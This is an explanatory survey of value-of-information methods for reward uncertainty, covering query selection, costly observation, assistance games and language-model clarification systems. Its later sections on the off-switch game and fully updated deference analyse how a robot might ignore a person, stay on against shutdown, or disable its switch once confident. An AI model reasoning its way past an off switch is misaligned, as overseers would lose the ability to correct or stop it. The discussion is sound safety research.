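Two answers can be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose the reward is in the room with the user's favourite colour. One room is red and the other blue, but the robot doesn't know which is which or which colour the user prefers, and it considers all the combinations equally likely. Learning only the favourite colour doesn't tell it which room to enter, and neither does learning only which room is red. Each answer alone is therefore worth zero, but at γ = 0.9 the two together are worth 4.5.

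Repeating a weak question can have the same effect. At p = 0.7, one adviser who is right 65% of the time can't change the robot's choice. If two such advisers answer independently and both say "B", going to B becomes the better choice. The probability that R_B is right and both say "B" is 0.3 × 0.65² = 0.127, and the probability that R_A is right and both say "B" is 0.7 × 0.35² = 0.086, so the pair is worth 9 × 0.041 = 0.37. Four such advisers are worth 0.72.

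If each answer reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, an agent that looks only one question ahead won't ask anything, because it expects no gain from the first answer alone. A better plan is to consult the first adviser, and consult the second only if the first says "B", which happens 44% of the time. The answers then reduce the reward by 0.144 on average, leaving a net gain of about 0.22.

Looking one question ahead can also fail to distinguish good questions from poor ones. Suppose again that exactly one of ten permanent rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, and the robot has no idea which. The robot could ask "Is it room 1?" or "Is it one of rooms 1 to 5?" Either question raises its chance of choosing correctly, on average, from 0.1 to 0.2, so at γ = 0.9 both are worth 0.9. Their values differ greatly if the robot can ask more questions afterward.

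| Yes/no questions asked | Value when asking about one room at a time | Value when halving the possible rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The robot can find the right room in at most four questions by halving the remaining rooms each time. The third question adds four times as much value as the first, so the robot might never ask the first if it weighed the burden of each question only against that question's immediate gain.

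### Which questions to consider

There are usually far too many possible questions to evaluate. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) proves that if an agent can ask only one question, and the question can have only k answers, it loses nothing by considering only questions of the form "Which of these k policies is best?"

This is because any question with k answers leads the agent to one of k policies, one for each answer. If the agent instead asks "Which of these k policies is best?", the user picks the one that earns most, whatever the reward function is. The original question led to one of the same k policies, so it can't have done better.

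A robot must choose between two permanent rooms whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, learning both rewards is worth 1.5. Learning only whether room A's reward is above 0.5 is worth 1.125. If it is, the robot chooses A and expects 0.75 per step, and otherwise it chooses B and expects 0.5. Learning A's exact reward is also worth 1.125, because the extra precision never changes the robot's choice. Learning which room is better is worth the full 1.5, even though the robot still knows neither reward, because knowing them would not change its choice.

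A bound query is a question about whether a reward exceeds some number. Regan and Boutilier choose each bound query to reduce worst-case regret, and found that this could produce near-optimal policies without the user specifying the whole reward function precisely. Worst-case regret also gives a sound reason to stop asking, because once some policy has a worst-case regret of δ, no further question can be worth more than δ, whatever the prior over the remaining reward functions.

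Comparing individual policies is no longer enough when the agent can ask several questions. Cohn, Singh and Durfee give an example with four policies that the user might rank in any order. With two yes/no questions that each compare two policies, the agent can rule out at most two of the four. If it first asks which pair contains the best policy, and then which member of that pair is better, it always finds the best one. Cohn et al. prove that questions about sets of policies are sufficient in general, but note that people would find them hard to answer unless the sets correspond to familiar categories.

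Even for the simple kind of question, finding the best one by checking every combination means evaluating m^k questions, where m is the number of policies and k is the number of answers. Viappiani and Boutilier showed in 2010 that the agent can instead build a question greedily, adding whichever policy raises the question's value most, and still achieve at least 63% of the best possible value. For 1,000 policies and four answers, this takes about 16,000 updates of the agent's beliefs instead of 4 trillion.

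### Computing the value of a question

Cohn's thesis shows the calculation for a natural type of question, "What would you do in state s?" The agent starts with a finite list of candidate reward functions.

1. It solves the planning problem for each candidate once, and stores the best return available after each action in each state.
2. It predicts the user's answer. Under a given reward function, the user names action a with probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the best return after taking a in s. A high α means that the user rarely names a worse action.
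3. For each possible answer, it updates the probabilities of the candidates by Bayes' rule and averages their rewards to get R̄_j.
4. It solves the planning problem for each R̄_j, averages the optimal values, and subtracts V*(R̄).

The last step takes most of the time. The stored solutions don't help, because the mean of several candidates is usually not on the list. In a grid of 441 squares with four possible moves, choosing one question this way can require solving 441 × 4 = 1,764 planning problems.

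If the possible answers form a continuous range, the agent can sample them. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues found that 500 samples gave a good approximation for questions about rewards in their small test problems.

Another way to save time is to group similar answers. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, bound the difference between two optimal values by the largest difference between the two mean reward functions, divided by 1−γ. The agent can therefore cluster answers that lead to similar means and solve one planning problem per cluster. (As printed, their theorem compares the averages E[V*(R)] instead, and that version is false. An even split between R_A and R_B has the same mean as certainty that both rooms pay 0.5, but at γ = 0.9 the averages are 9 and 4.5. The proof and the algorithm use the optimal values for the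 means, where the bound is correct.)

Their paper also deals with users who take time to reply. The agent must choose a question together with a temporary policy to follow while it waits, because an answer is worth more if it arrives when the agent can use it. For each question, the algorithm adds up the penalty for asking, the mean reward the agent collects while waiting, and the expected optimal value from the agent's state when the reply arrives.

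### Experiments on asking a person

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues tested one-question lookahead in two small worlds, a tree and a grid. In the tree, the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four states, each with a possible reward of 0, 1 or 2. The grid has nine squares, with possible rewards of −10, −2, 0 and 1. The agent could learn the reward distribution of one state before acting. The researchers drew 10,000 worlds from the prior, measured how much each answer raised the agent's return, and repeated this ten times.

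| Average gain from one answer about rewards | Tree | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random question | 0.053 | 0.85 |
| Question with the highest expected gain | 0.058 | 1.23 |
| Best single question in hindsight | 0.059 | 1.34 |
| Best question for each world in hindsight | 0.127 | 4.04 |

No real agent could use either of the last two methods. Choosing by expected gain came close to the best single question in both worlds, as expected when the agent can ask only once. The answers were worth very little in the tree because the agent had little control there. One action moved it to a given next state with probability 0.9, and the other did so with probability 0.8.

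When the agent could ask two questions in the grid, choosing each one by its immediate gain was worth 2.31. The best fixed pair was worth less, 2.13, because the agent couldn't adapt its second question to the first answer. So looking one question ahead did well here, although it isn't guaranteed to in general.

It can also make the agent too willing to ask. In a version of the tree where the transition probabilities were unknown instead of the rewards, the agent expected to gain 0.021 from its question. Asking added only 0.016 if the agent was going to receive one random piece of information afterwards, and 0.012 if it was going to receive two.

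Cohn's thesis compares choosing questions by expected gain with active sampling, a rule that takes less computation and asks about the state where the best action is most uncertain. The first test was a grid of 441 squares with 2,500 candidate reward functions, each with two regions that could be good or bad. Choosing by expected gain was best for the first question at all four discount rates. At γ = 0.2, active sampling did about as badly as asking at random, because it asked about squares too far away to matter. However, there was little to gain from asking, since the average loss was below 0.001 even before the agent asked anything.

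At γ = 0.99, active sampling was better after four or five questions. Each rule evaluates only the next question, and questions that reduce uncertainty sometimes work better in combination, as they do with the ten rooms. At γ = 0.999, choosing questions by expected gain was again better. The agent would spend so long near the goal that a few steps through a bad region hardly mattered, so it asked about the area around the goal.

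In a driving simulation with 1,000 candidate reward functions, active sampling evaluated each question about 200 times faster than the expected-gain rule. It found better questions when time was short, but the expected-gain rule overtook it once about three seconds were available. Combining the two rules worked at least as well as using either alone at every time limit. The combined method used active sampling to rank 16 random questions by uncertainty, then calculated the expected gain for as many as time allowed, starting from the top.

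### Paying for each look at the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that receives rewards as usual but must pay a cost c to see each one. A clinical trial is like this when measuring each patient's outcome requires an expensive test.

In the simplest case, an agent chooses among the same several options for n rounds. If it observes rewards for free, its worst-case total loss grows in proportion to √n. If each observation subtracts c from its reward, the loss grows in proportion to n^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is 464 instead of 100. When two options are nearly equally good, trying the worse one loses almost no reward, but each observation used to tell them apart still subtracts c, however small the difference.

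In this repeated choice, the agent should look for a while and then stop for good. Once it stops, it learns nothing new and has fewer rounds left to use an answer, so looking can only become less worthwhile. But if the agent valued one look at a time, it would stop too early, because a single look rarely changes which option seems best and so would seem worthless. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many looks it would take to change which option seems best. The agent keeps looking as long as the cost of that many looks is less than a set multiple of its expected loss from committing now.

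An agent that knows its environment can also choose which states' rewards to observe. The opening position in chess occurs once in every game, so its reward can't affect which policy is best. In one test of this idea, each observation carried a penalty, and the agent moved through a corridor that ended in a choice between two states. Methods that estimated the value of knowing each state's reward did best there because they didn't observe the rewards of the unavoidable states. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, the same methods earned more reward but made so many observations that they did worse overall. When the penalty was 10 per observation, never observing did remarkably well in the chain.

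The rule about unavoidable states depends on the prior, and in these experiments the states' rewards were independent under the prior. But if the first state of a corridor gives a reward under R_A and none under R_B, the robot can learn which room to choose at the end by looking there once.

### Ignoring observations on purpose

Observations take time to plan for even when they are free, because the number of possible observation sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) describes a planner that skips this work when the observations wouldn't help much. At each belief, the planner ignores the next observation if doing so loses no more than a fraction κ of the value of a plan that responds to it.

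They prove that over d steps the total loss is at most

κ × R_max/(1−γ) × (1−γ^d)/(1−γ).

With κ = 0.01, R_max = 1, γ = 0.9 and a long horizon, this comes to 1, or a tenth of the largest possible return. Small losses can add up because the planner may skip an observation at every step.

The planner performed better than all three alternatives in simulated tasks of tracking a target, collecting rocks and tagging a moving opponent. Each result was an average over 1,000 trials. The tagging task has about 1.5 million possible observations, so a standard planner with limited time can't look far ahead. An alternative that ignored every observation still did better in two of the three tasks than a planner that favoured actions with high observation entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next observation is. The entropy rule was the worst in all three. Laouar and colleagues explain that it can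 lead the planner to choose actions that yield observations unrelated to the reward.

These tasks involve uncertainty about the state of the world, but the method would also work for an agent that is unsure of its reward function. Laouar and colleagues prefer a relative threshold because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. But, like regret divided by the optimal value, it changes when a constant is added to every reward. In the two-room world at γ = 0.9, suppose an observation raises the robot's return from 8.5 to 9. The gain is 5.6% of the new return. If every state gives an extra 1 per step, the same observation raises the return from 18.5 to 19, and the gain is 2.6%. A planner with κ = 0.05 would use the observation in the first case and ignore it in the second, although the gain is 0.5 in both.

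## AI assistants that are unsure what their users want

When a machine acts for a person, the value of reward information affects whether the machine checks with the person before acting and whether it lets the person stop it. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind assistance games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

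### Letting a person press the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents the simplest assistance game. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

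A rational person lets the robot go ahead only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the person, the robot has to decide by the average, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's incentive to wait is the difference:

incentive = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is the value of reward information for a robot with two policies, one worth U and the other worth 0, so it can't be negative. The person's decision reveals only the sign of U, which is all the robot needs to choose between them.

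To see where the incentive comes from, write E[U] as the average gain minus the average loss, where the gain is max(U, 0) and the loss is max(−U, 0). Substituting this into the formula gives

incentive = min(average gain, average loss).

The incentive is the average loss the person prevents if the robot would otherwise act, or the average gain the person allows if it would otherwise switch itself off.

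Suppose a cleaning robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. Throwing them away is worth 10 if they are rubbish and −40 if the person needs them. The last column shows the incentive if the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Probability that the papers are rubbish | Best result without the person | Result of waiting | Incentive to wait | Incentive if the person can err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
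| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 | −0.63 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

If the person is rational, the robot's incentive to wait falls to zero as the robot becomes sure of the sign of U. Uncertainty about only the size of U gives it no reason to wait.

The incentive can also fall much faster than the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve. If the curve's mean is 1, the incentive is 0.40 when the standard deviation is 2, 0.083 when it is 1, and 0.004 when it is 0.5.

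### When the person is wrong or uninformed

In the last column, the incentive turns negative once the robot is more than about 97% sure that the papers are rubbish. Above that level, it expects a better result from ignoring the person. Sometimes we want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to a robot that is confident and mistaken.

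They also prove that a robot with no doubt about U will wait only for a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a machine that has to estimate the person's utilities from what they communicate. If the person isn't fully rational, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

Designers might try to solve this by making the robot less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the extra doubt made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, because it became worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

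A rational person can also lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

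| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75, because a person on version 1.0 who can't see the code no longer blocks old code that works.

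Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the person sees everything the assistant sees, and that it never needs to wait if it sees everything the person sees. When each sees something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less often.

### Fully updated deference

If a machine defers to a person only because the person knows something it doesn't, it has no reason to defer once it has learned that. *Problem of fully updated deference* is the standard statement of this objection. It also argues that a machine that expects to learn later may resist being switched off now.

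For example, suppose a machine considers three goals equally likely. It earns 10 if it pursues the right one and 0 otherwise. People working without the machine would earn 6, because they know the goal but are less capable. If the machine has to guess, it earns 3.3 on average, so it does better to let people switch it off. But if it can learn the goal by watching them for one step, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, watching and then acting earns 9. Even if it had to watch for four steps, it would earn 6.6, which is still more than 6. The machine therefore does best to stay on, even while it is unsure of the goal.

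Making the goal harder to learn doesn't solve the problem. The machine let people switch it off only because it believed that they act on the right goal, which makes their actions evidence about that goal. If it could learn nothing more about the goal from observation, it would plan for the mean reward function and expect no benefit from leaving the decision to people.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this machine is right to stay on, because people get 9 instead of 6 as long as the true goal is among the three. The danger comes from a prior that leaves out the true goal, as when the earlier robot ruled out R_B. Suppose people want a fourth thing that none of the machine's plans contribute to. The machine's expected reward for staying on is still 9, but people get 0 instead of 6. More evidence won't fix this, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

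Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. This AI has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

Both sides can agree that everything depends on the prior and still disagree about what follows. The defenders see the remaining task as finding a prior that leads to the right goal. The critics want an off switch because they don't think anyone knows how to write such a prior. The critics seem right on this point, because the machine's incentive to wait protects people only from mistakes it considers possible, and people most need an off switch for the mistakes it has ruled out.

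The original game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the person's decision, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences.

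### Making corrections count

Even a machine whose prior includes the right goal can be hard to correct in time. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants one of two shapes. For the first shape, the person's next block has to go at the side, while for the second, the side and the top are equally good.

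Let b be the robot's initial probability for the first shape. A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that the person simply makes a good move for their goal, choosing at random if there are two. After seeing a block placed at the side, it updates to

b / (b + (1−b)/2) = 2b/(1+b).

If b is 0.3, this comes to 0.46, so the robot still builds the second shape. Putting a block on top would only confirm its mistake. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape. The correction is too weak to change the robot's plan, as an adviser's answer can be.

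Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes people also choose their moves to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would do best to place a block on top, since that removes all doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean that the person wants the first shape. They prove that, for a certain class of assistance games, one round of this reasoning gives both players an optimal strategy and lets the person correct the robot whatever it believed at first. The robot can therefore learn a goal it considered unlikely, but only if its prior gives that goal some probability.

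In larger problems, the person and the machine may never work out the best way to cooperate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game repeated for T rounds, in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. Its algorithms guarantee about 63% of what the best pair of policies would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

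Another approach is to give the machine a reason to defer that doesn't depend on gaining information. The title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* refers to utilities that allow one consideration to outweigh any amount of another. A machine that put obeying a shutdown order above every other reward would obey even if it had nothing left to learn.

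### Estimating the value of a question with a language model

An assistant built on a language model often receives requests that could mean several things. Two systems from 2026 decide whether to ask the user a question by estimating the value of asking it. The calculation follows the steps in Cohn's thesis, but the language model has to supply the probabilities because they aren't given in advance. The model estimates how likely each possible intent is, proposes questions, simulates the user's answers and updates its estimates after each answer. The system then compares the average result of asking, minus the burden on the user, with the result of acting now.

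*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed lists of possibilities where possible, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, and questions with a limited set of answers. REVOIR, the system in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), must handle open-ended requests. When answering ambiguous questions, it writes out five possible intents in ordinary language and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts answers and grades them against each intent.

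This method takes account of the stakes, unlike a rule that asks questions until the model is confident enough. In one comparison by Dong and colleagues, each question subtracted 0.05 from the score, a correct guess at an animal added 1, and a correct medical diagnosis added 10. A question that raises the chance of being right by three percentage points therefore adds an expected 0.03 in the animal game, less than the 0.05 penalty, but 0.3 in the medical case. In the animal game, their system stopped after eight questions with the right answer, while a rule that required 90% confidence asked 17. In the medical case, the confidence rule stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while their system asked 13 and got it right.

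### How well the estimates work

Dong and colleagues tested their method on animal guessing, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model was confident, letting the model decide and never asking. By their count, the method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison was demanding because the best number of questions or confidence threshold differed between tasks, and the competing methods could use whichever setting had worked best. Some of the matches were slight losses. In one, always asking up to the limit scored 14.40 out of 20 and the new method scored 14.14.

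The table shows how the method did with Gemini-2.5-Flash on animal guessing and diagnosis combined as questions became more expensive.

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Score of that method | Score of Dong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
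| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

In the last row, the system did worse than one that never asked questions. Unless this was due to chance, it must have overestimated what its questions were worth, because with accurate estimates each question it asked would on average gain more than the penalty for asking it. The likely source of the error is the language model's probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found to be reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

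Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household assistant that cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. A version that saw examples of other users' preferences satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied 50–52%, about the same as a method that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions.

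With the examples, REVOIR did about six points better than always asking. Choosing when to ask can't explain this by itself, since knowing more would never make an ideal planner satisfy fewer preferences. Some of the improvement must come from better guesses about the user or better use of the answers.

Both systems look only one question ahead, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. They also measure the burden on users only roughly. Dong and colleagues subtract the same amount for every question, and REVOIR counts words.

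### Letting the user correct the result

Asking often adds little when the user can cheaply correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose an assistant thinks its best reading of a request is right with probability p. The right result is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A question and its answer together cost the user c, a correction costs k, and either one settles what the user meant. Asking first earns 1 − c. Acting first earns 1 − (1−p)k on average, so it is better whenever

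(1−p)k < c.

Asking always burdens the user with a question, while acting first requires a correction only when the assistant guesses wrong. If the right result is worth 1, the assistant guesses right with probability p = 0.5, a question reduces the payoff by c = 0.2, and a correction reduces it by k = 0.1, then asking yields 0.8 and acting first yields 0.95 on average. If the first result were final, acting would yield only 0.5 on average, so the assistant should ask. Before these reductions, learning what the user wants is worth 0.5 in both cases, but when corrections are possible, learning it before acting saves only the 0.05 that corrections would take away on average.

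This assumes that a wrong result does no harm before the user corrects it. If the result does harm h, the assistant should ask when (1−p)(k+h) is greater than c, which in this example means h is above 0.3. A poor email draft is easy to correct, but it may not be once the assistant has sent it, just as a robot can't undo its choice of a permanent room.

REVOIR makes this comparison by simulating both the user's answers and their corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on ambiguous factual questions, first treating the assistant's answer as final and then letting a simulated user correct it. The table gives averages per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B, with REVOIR and its information-gain version at their largest word budgets.

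| Method | Questions, answer final | Questions, user can correct | Corrections | Correctness with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.56 |
| Same system, choosing by information gain | 9.06 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Ask until sure enough | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.54 |
| Model reasons and decides for itself | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The answers were about equally good, so the main difference was how much work the user had to do. REVOIR replaced more than half its questions with corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell at every word budget except the smallest, where it rose from 1.94 to 2.24.

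Real users may notice mistakes less reliably than the simulated user does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to read finished conversations and judge whether they would have been satisfied. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In six cases, people accepted an answer that looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A person who doesn't notice a mistake won't correct it, so an assistant that relies on corrections may ask too few questions.

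### Two reasons for not asking

An assistant may choose not to ask what its user wants, either because the answer would help little or because it misjudges how much the answer would help. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to know how much better it would have done if it had asked.

In one of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' experiments, there was little to gain from asking the user questions. For example, someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from five of them, so it didn't need to know which one the user meant. Like room C, such an answer is a compromise that does well under every likely intent. When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. However, the scoring didn't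 penalise length, and a user who wanted one name might have preferred a question.

When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini choose when to ask questions, it seems to have asked too few. They tested it at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low level, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. Asking could have helped, since REVOIR gave more correct answers with the same model when the first answer was final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning went into writing a better answer instead of considering whether the model had understood the question.

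Models also disagree about which information is worth having. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) showed 11 language models the same 142 arguments and asked whether each was worth pursuing for each of 71 topics. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.20 and 0.60. For one argument about multi-party systems, three models were almost certain it was worth pursuing on the topic of opposing collectivism, and three others scored it at or near zero. No decision depended on these judgements, so the study can't show which models were wrong. But it suggests that two assistants with the same instructions could ask their users about very different things.

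An assistant can't detect this kind of error by repeating the calculation that produced it. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that act on their own initiative, proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the assistant's beliefs. The assistant records what the user has explicitly permitted and chooses only among those actions. Being sure what the user wants doesn't count as permission, and neither does the user having accepted something similar before. Under this rule, a robot that was certain the papers were rubbish would still need permission to throw them away.
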